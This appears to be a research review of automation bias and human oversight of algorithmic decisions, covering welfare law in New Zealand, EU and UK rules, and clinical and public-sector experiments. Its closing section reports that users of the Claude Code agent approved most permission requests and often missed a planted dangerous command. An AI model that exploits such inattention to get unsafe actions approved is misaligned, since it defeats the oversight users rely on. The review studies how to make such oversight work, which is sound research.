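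The research they reviewed did suggest some remedies. Accountability again seems to reduce automation bias, and early evidence from simulated trials suggests that warning judges about a tool's low accuracy may help, which supports the approach in *Loomis*. Designs that force users to stop and think may also reduce over-reliance, but users tend to like them less. The reviewers also noticed that some officials follow an algorithm mainly when it confirms what they already suspected. These officials may appear to exercise independent judgement because they sometimes override the tool.

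The guide recommends that whoever buys a system check it against the six principles from the 2019 paper. This takes little effort and happens while an agency can still change the design. But the review found too little about automation bias in government to show that the checklist prevents it. The checklist also omits the basic legal question of whether a statute requires a particular person to make the decision. Its instruction to buyers to bar staff from interfering with the machine's outputs leaves out the condition, stated earlier in the guide, that the machine must clearly outperform them. Someone who read only the checklist might therefore stop staff from correcting a mediocre tool.

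### Law and policy since 2019

Article 14 of the EU's 2024 AI Act requires the makers of high-risk systems to design them so that overseers can understand their limits, override them and remain aware of the tendency to over-rely on them, which the Act calls automation bias. The Act originally set August 2026 as the starting date for most of these systems, but in November 2025 the European Commission proposed a delay, to December 2027 at the latest for uses such as welfare and policing. Awareness alone is a weak remedy, and an override button helps only if the overseer notices an error.

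The UK's Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 deals more directly with people who review decisions in name only. It treats a decision as solely automated unless there was "meaningful human involvement", so rubber-stamping should not be enough, though courts and regulators still have to work out what "meaningful" requires. The Act also allows more decisions to be made without a human, except where they rely on sensitive data. People must be given information about these decisions and be able to contest them and obtain human intervention. These safeguards resemble the Otago combination of human review with a right to know.

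In Australia, the independent MP Kate Chaney introduced a bill on automated government decisions in September 2026. According to the machine-written summary in OPAX's *Automated Decision-Making (Safeguards and Transparency) Bill 2026* (2026), the bill would prevent agencies from automating discretionary judgements, with some exceptions. That is close to the Otago researchers' caution about discretion and much narrower than section 495A.

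New Zealand has relied more on voluntary commitments. In the 2020 Algorithm Charter, agencies promise transparency and human oversight, but Bocacao and colleagues point out that nobody enforces it. No agency had published a completed assessment using the charter's impact toolkit, which came out in December 2023. The Public Service AI Framework adds principles for responsible use and is part of the national AI strategy of July 2025, according to the Government Chief Digital Officer's *Artificial intelligence (AI)* page. The government has promised a central AI register by 2027. Bocacao and colleagues trace the recommendation for a register back to the 2019 Otago report, though this doesn't show that the report persuaded the government to promise one.

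Unlike the 2019 report, Bocacao and colleagues think that the fundamental law for government AI is already adequate and that agencies mainly need a single technical manual. The Official Information Act 1982 entitles people to the reasons for decisions that affect them, and they argue that this rules out systems that can offer only a plausible story after the fact. The Act applies whether or not a human was involved in the decision, so an agency can't avoid it by adding a nominal reviewer. But people still have to ask for the reasons, and the 2019 report doubted that individuals could carry that burden. An explanation of a score also doesn't show that the official considered the score. The white paper describes automation bias as relatively straightforward to tackle when a tool makes a single prediction, but the Otago argument was largely about tools of that kind.

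Welfare has since become the main dispute. 1News' *Govt lauds new law allowing AI to make benefit decisions* (2026) reported that Parliament passed a law under urgency in May 2026 that lets the Ministry of Social Development approve automated systems "to make any decision" under specified provisions, "with appropriate safeguards". The ministry's *Regulatory Impact Statement Automated decision making in the welfare system* reported that it already used automation in some processes that contained discretionary decisions, including medical reviews, and discussed the need for clear legislative authority. The new law follows the Otago advice to obtain that authority, but "appropriate safeguards" is a much looser condition than requiring a system to outperform the staff it replaces.

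The ministry says it will automate only simple, rules-based decisions that need no discretion. Waatea News' *Welfare Warning* reported that these can include stopping a benefit. ACC's claims tool, by contrast, can't decline anyone. People can also disagree about which decisions need discretion. RNZ (2025) reported that when an earlier bill proposed automating benefit sanctions, the Law Society objected that some sanctions involve evaluative judgement. Parliament passed the 2026 law without a select committee stage. The Human Rights Commission warned that this removed a critical chance to test the safeguards, according to CCS Disability Action's *A machine should never decide if a disabled person survives* (2026).

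The Maxim Institute, a New Zealand think tank, recommends that AI support human decisions about people's entitlements rather than replace them, according to Waatea News' *AI Welfare Law Sparks Democracy Fears as New Report Sounds Alarm*. The Otago researchers' argument suggests this may not be enough, because a caseworker who spends all day approving recommended stoppages may protect nobody. Their argument justifies full automation only if the systems clearly outperform the ministry's staff. The ministry is removing automation from some food and dental grants to strengthen human involvement. Whether that improves the decisions will depend partly on whether staff assess the applications themselves or start from a computer's recommendation.

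## Does the evidence gathered since 2019 support the argument?

In 2019 the Otago researchers had to rely largely on evidence from cockpits and control rooms. Since then, others have tested how professionals handle advice from AI, most often in medicine, where experimenters can safely give doctors wrong diagnoses of invented patients. Wrong advice misleads many of the professionals tested. It is less clear that better tools make people worse at catching errors, and the 2019 argument depends on that claim.

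### Clinicians given wrong advice

In the summer of 2025, 44 physicians in Pakistan diagnosed six written cases with optional help from ChatGPT. All had completed 20 hours of training in AI, including how to evaluate its output critically. Half received the chatbot's unaltered advice, and the other half received advice with deliberate errors in three of the six cases. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports that the group given flawed advice scored 73.3% for diagnostic reasoning, compared with 84.9% for the other group. About 70% of participants chose to use the chatbot, according to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*.

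Because the comparison group had correct AI advice, the trial can't show whether the errors made physicians do worse than they would have without AI. A simulated study of 223 healthcare professionals did make that comparison. The review *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* reports that wrong recommendations made participants significantly less accurate than they were without AI, while correct ones greatly improved their accuracy.

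A doctor who agrees with a wrong suggestion might have made the same mistake without it. Cusacovich, Pinilla and Garcia Castro (2026) accounted for this in *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations*. Thirteen family doctors in Spain held 260 spoken consultations with simulated patients. A program produced diagnoses in every consultation, but the doctors could see them in only some. When the program was wrong, doctors gave the same wrong diagnosis 55.8% of the time if they saw its suggestion and 38.8% of the time if they didn't. Much of the apparent deference was therefore ordinary error, and the remaining difference was not statistically significant. Doctors included the right diagnosis among their top three in 74.6% of consultations with the program's help and 62.3% without it. The cases were deliberately difficult, and at least one author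 is affiliated with the program's maker.

Evidence from real clinics is scarcer. In one trial, *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions*, researchers compared physicians' notes from consultations with and without a chatbot's assistance. They could hardly tell the notes apart, and they found no significant differences in diagnosis, tests or treatment plans. This is good evidence against wholesale copying, but it doesn't show what the physicians did when the chatbot was wrong.

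### Do better tools make people less careful?

Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026), in *What is Human in Judgment?*, cite a 2016 review by Lyell and Coiera to support the idea that more accurate tools cause more automation bias. The review found that people made significantly more automation bias errors when the automation's accuracy was constantly very high than when it alternated between high and low. But that comparison changes both the level of accuracy and its steadiness. The 1992 gauge experiment separated the two and found that only steadiness mattered.

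A study of mammograms by Dratsch and colleagues is more informative about how trust forms. *Augmentation or erosion?* reports that 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms with suggestions from what they believed was a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to establish the system's credibility, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. Inexperienced radiologists gave the right rating 79.7% of the time when the suggestion was right, but only 19.8% of the time when it was wrong. For very experienced radiologists, accuracy fell from 82.3% to 45.5%.

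The radiologists kept following a product that was wrong on 30% of cases. This is a problem for the Otago option of using a plainly imperfect tool so that people stay alert. That option depends on users seeing the tool's mistakes, and a good first impression may hide them for some time. Officials who get little feedback are even less likely to notice them.

An experiment on explanations also fits badly with the idea that people watch weak tools more closely. In *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy* (Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues, 2026), 101 American radiologists diagnosed 20 cases each, some alone and some with advice from the language model GPT-4. Depending on the group, the advice was a single diagnosis (right in 75% of cases), a ranked list of five (top answer right in 65%) or a diagnosis with step-by-step reasoning (right in 80%). When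 the top or only answer was wrong, radiologists gave it anyway in 63% to 80% of cases with the list, 25% to 31% with the single diagnosis and 30% with step-by-step reasoning. They therefore repeated errors most often when the advice was least reliable. The format may explain this better than the reliability does. The three versions also erred on partly different cases, some of which radiologists might have got wrong alone.

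The recent studies therefore support the claim that people follow a trusted tool even when it is wrong. They do not show that people catch a smaller share of errors as the tool becomes more accurate, and none of them finds a decline steep enough to make a good tool with a supervisor perform worse than a mediocre tool with one.

### Officials and algorithmic advice

The strongest contrary evidence comes from public administration. Saar Alon-Barkat and Madalina Busuioc (2023), in *Human–AI Interactions in Public Sector Decision Making*, reported three experiments in the Netherlands. Participants made decisions about teachers' employment using a prediction of each teacher's performance that conflicted with other evidence. Some believed that an algorithm had made the prediction, and others that a human expert had. Participants were no more likely to follow the algorithm than the expert in the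 first experiment (605 people), the second (904 people) or the third (1,345 civil servants).

In the second study, participants did show what the researchers call selective adherence. They were more likely to follow a prediction of poor performance when the teacher belonged to a negatively stereotyped ethnic minority, whether the advice came from an algorithm or a person. The civil servants did not show this pattern. Alon-Barkat and Busuioc suggest that the civil servants were more alert to discrimination because of a recent scandal in which Dutch authorities had relied on a discriminatory algorithm in handling childcare benefits.

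These studies count against the idea that officials defer to algorithms more than to experts. They are weaker evidence against complacency, because an official who defers equally to both may still approve every recommendation. The participants also had no previous experience with the algorithm, and in the Otago account, people become less vigilant after a run of good results.

*'Just like I thought'* reports that Dutch police officers who tried a mock predictive policing system also used its advice selectively. They trusted and followed recommendations that matched their own intuition, and explanations did not affect their trust. Such officers could correct some faulty recommendations, but they would also resist sound advice that contradicts a prejudice.

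The Otago paper's anecdote about caseworkers tempted to defer to software came from Allegheny County. *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova, 2020) examined what the county's call workers actually did. The software gives each call about a child a risk score from 1 to 20, and the worker decides whether to send someone to investigate. After its launch in August 2016, a technical fault fed some wrong inputs into the model, so workers sometimes saw incorrect scores. The researchers studied 11,802 calls, from before and after the launch, in which workers were free to decide.

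Workers did respond to the tool, investigating more of the high-scoring calls and fewer of the low-scoring ones than before. But they often recognized faulty scores. Among calls shown with scores between 11 and 15, they investigated almost 60% of those the fault had underrated and about 30% of the others. The visits that followed suggest they had good reason, since social workers accepted more than half of the underrated families for services, compared with 15% of the rest.

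The workers were less successful with scores that were too high. The tool marked the highest-risk calls for mandatory investigation, and a worker needed a supervisor's approval to dismiss one. Workers investigated 66% of all calls marked this way and 57% of those marked by mistake, so they showed some ability to spot the mistakes but still investigated most of them.

This evidence comes from real behaviour in a high-stakes job, so it carries more weight than an anecdote about temptation, but it has limits. Most of the scoring errors were mild, and a score counted as wrong if it differed from what the model should have calculated, whether or not it was wrong about the child. The workers could also look up the underlying records, and they had learned the job before the tool existed. De-Arteaga and colleagues ask whether people who start after a tool is introduced would do as well. Their question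 extends the Otago researchers' worry about fading skills to newcomers who never acquired those skills.

The Allegheny tool predicts an uncertain future and is often wrong, so the Otago researchers could place it among the imperfect tools that leave people alert. Their rule would not have barred the workers from overriding it. But the case shows the danger of barring staff too readily, because workers who could see both the score and the file limited the damage from a fault nobody had planned for.

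Differences between participants may explain part of the disagreement among studies. The *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) lists nine studies that found automation bias and four that did not. All four had experts doing tasks from their own field, while several of the nine used paid online workers with no stake in the answer. The evidence of bias was much weaker where experts did realistic work, though experts can still show bias, as in the mammogram study.

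Kahn and colleagues compared 236 cadets at West Point, the US military academy, with 702 members of the public of similar age and education. Everyone identified a military target, received advice from an algorithm or a human analyst, and could then change their answer. Cadets followed wrong AI advice 8.3% of the time and the public 18.2%. The researchers think military education and exposure to AI may account for the gap, but they can't separate the effect of training from the kind of person who enters West Point. Both figures may be low because everyone answered before seeing any advice.

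### Fading skills

A disputed study in medicine has now tested Bainbridge's warning about lost skill. Budzyń and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, studied 19 experienced doctors at four Polish centres that had begun using AI to spot growths in the bowel. They compared only examinations done without AI, from the three months before its introduction and the three months after. The share in which doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can become cancerous, fell from 28.4% of 795 examinations to 22.4% of 648.

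The study was observational and other things changed over those months, so it doesn't establish the obvious explanation, that doctors who had grown used to the software's prompts looked less carefully without them. The centres' total number of colonoscopies rose from 795 to 1,382, so busier doctors may have had less time for each patient. When doctors did use AI, the detection rate was 25.3%, also lower than before its introduction. Loss of unaided skill can't easily explain that, but a heavier workload or a different mix of patients could. Three months is also a short time for doctors who had each performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies to lose a skill, although a habit of attention might change that quickly.

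Whether such a loss would matter depends on how often doctors have to work without the software. *Improvement in adenoma detection rate by artificial intelligence-assisted colonoscopy* reports a Danish trial of 795 patients, in which doctors found adenomas in 59.1% of patients with AI and 46.6% without it. Doctors who always use the software could lose some unaided skill and still find more growths. The loss would matter during an outage, or with a kind of growth that the software misses.

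### Sharing the work

The largest body of evidence on combining people and machines partly supports the Otago rule. *When Combinations of Humans and AI Are Useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 106 experiments published between 2020 and 2023. On average, people working with AI did better than people alone, but worse than either the people or the AI alone, whichever was better. The losses were concentrated in decision-making tasks. Adding a person tended to lower performance when the AI was better than the people, but the combination tended to beat both when the people were better.

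A 2025 review of 52 clinical studies, quoted by Medical Economics, likewise concluded that teams of physicians and AI did no better than medical AI alone. Complacency can't be the main reason for results like these. A person who approved everything would match the machine, so a team that does worse than its machine must include people who override correct advice. This strengthens the Otago case for letting a clearly superior tool work unsupervised, though for a different reason from the one the 2019 paper emphasises.

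Neither review contains much evidence about DCAF, the division of work that the Otago researchers prefer. In most of the experiments, the person and the machine worked on the same question. Vaccaro and colleagues found only three experiments that assigned them separate subtasks in advance, too few to show whether doing so helps.

A large Swedish trial of breast screening, MASAI, comes closer. Gommers and colleagues reported its full results in *The Lancet* in January 2026. Normally two radiologists read every mammogram. In the AI group, software scored each examination from 1 to 10, one radiologist read those scoring up to 9, and two read those scoring 10. Among about 106,000 women, screening with AI detected 80.5% of cancers, compared with 73.8% for standard double reading, without more false alarms. Earlier results had shown that the radiologists' reading workload was 44% lower in the AI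 group.

The software thus determined how much human attention each woman's images received, though a radiologist still looked at all of them. This divided the labour less strictly than the Otago researchers recommend, because the radiologists could see the software's score and the areas it had marked. By the Otago account, a low score might have made the single reader careless. If that had happened often, more cancers should have been diagnosed between screenings, but there were 12% fewer, though the difference was not statistically significant. So a mostly reliable tool, watched by a person who could see its output, did no detectable harm on the scale of a national programme. This may be because the radiologists were reading images rather than approving the software's verdicts.

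### Testing the remedies

Airport security has used planted errors for many years. Software superimposes images of weapons on X-rays of real luggage and tells the screener afterwards whether they noticed. The method addresses a well-established weakness in visual search. *Low Target Prevalence Is a Stubborn Source of Errors in Visual Search Tasks* (Wolfe and colleagues, 2007) found that people miss far more targets when only 1% or 2% of images contain one than when half do. Several attempts to correct this failed, but short bursts of practice with many targets and full feedback worked. People then kept up their detection through periods with few targets and no feedback.

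This is encouraging for catch trials, and it suggests that feedback and clustering matter as well as the occasional surprise. But a caseworker checking a benefit decision has to judge whether the reasoning holds, which is less clear-cut than whether a suitcase contains a gun. Practice at spotting planted errors may only teach caseworkers to spot the kinds of error that the agency thought of planting.

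Some evidence also supports asking people to decide before they see the machine's answer. *Understanding the influence of design-related factors on human–AI teaming* reports face-matching experiments in which performance dropped steeply whenever the AI was wrong, and cites preliminary evidence that an independent first decision reduces over-reliance. However, deciding first may also make people less likely to accept correct advice. In *Who Goes First?* (2022), Fogliato and colleagues had 19 veterinary radiologists read X-rays with an AI tool. Those who recorded a provisional answer first were less likely to agree with the tool, whether or not it was right. They took no longer over the task, which weakens the objection that deciding first takes too much time. An agency would benefit mainly where people follow a tool too much, and would get worse decisions where the tool is much better than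 they are.

In an experiment with 2,784 participants, described in the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), people labelling data were less likely to fix an AI's mistakes when fixing them took extra effort or when they held more favourable views of AI. An agency that requires a written justification for every override, but none for an approval, is therefore pushing its staff towards approval. The report also lists accountability, the task and the interface among the things that change the size of automation bias.

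General warnings still seem to have little effect. The physicians in Pakistan had been trained to evaluate AI output critically, but wrong advice still lowered their scores. The study had no untrained group, so it cannot show whether the training helped. This is the closest recent parallel to giving a judge a list of cautions about a risk score. It provides little evidence about the effect of a more specific warning that a particular tool is often wrong.

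### One assistant, many tasks

The 2019 paper assumes that an agency can find out how reliable a tool is. ACC's claims software does one job, so ACC could test it on past claims. A general-purpose assistant may summarise medical reports, add up people's incomes and recommend refusals, and be excellent at one of these tasks and poor at another. Its reliability may vary even within a single task. GPT-4's accuracy on the radiology cases varied with the answer format that Spitzer and colleagues requested.

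An agency could still apply the better-than-human threshold to each task separately, as the Otago researchers recommend doing for the parts of a decision. It would have to repeat the tests whenever the supplier changed the model. Staff would also have to decide how far to trust the assistant on each task, even though it sounds equally fluent in all of them. Someone who has seen it get hundreds of sums right may not think to check its reading of a doctor's letter.

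AI agents, which carry out a series of actions on a user's behalf, return people to an almost purely supervisory role. Claude Code, a programming agent made by Anthropic, by default asked users for permission before running commands or changing files. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes the resulting "approval fatigue", in which people stop paying close attention to what they approve. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approved 97% of these requests. Most of the commands were probably safe, so the approval rate alone doesn't show whether users were inattentive or using good judgement.

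Anthropic therefore ran what amounts to a large catch trial. It hired 1,053 professional testers for a coding study and, partway through each session, replaced one request with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers, or 13.6%, refused it. Testers caught about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session, but about 5% after 50 or more requests. Both rates are below what the official with the 97% tool needed to catch in the worked example, which was more than a third.

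The company published this result while replacing human approval with an automated check, so it had an interest in showing that people do the job badly. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but they were not working on their own projects and had little to lose. People who reached 50 requests may also have differed from those who met the dangerous command sooner. Still, the older monitoring experiments would predict the decline, and most testers missed the command even near the start, too early for boredom to explain much.

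Users behaved differently when Claude Code showed them a plan for a whole piece of work, rejecting 39% of plans. A plan gives people something substantial to think about, as the Otago researchers wanted the human part of a decision to do. But a user may reject a plan because it isn't what they had in mind, and that takes less vigilance than noticing one destructive command among fifty harmless ones.
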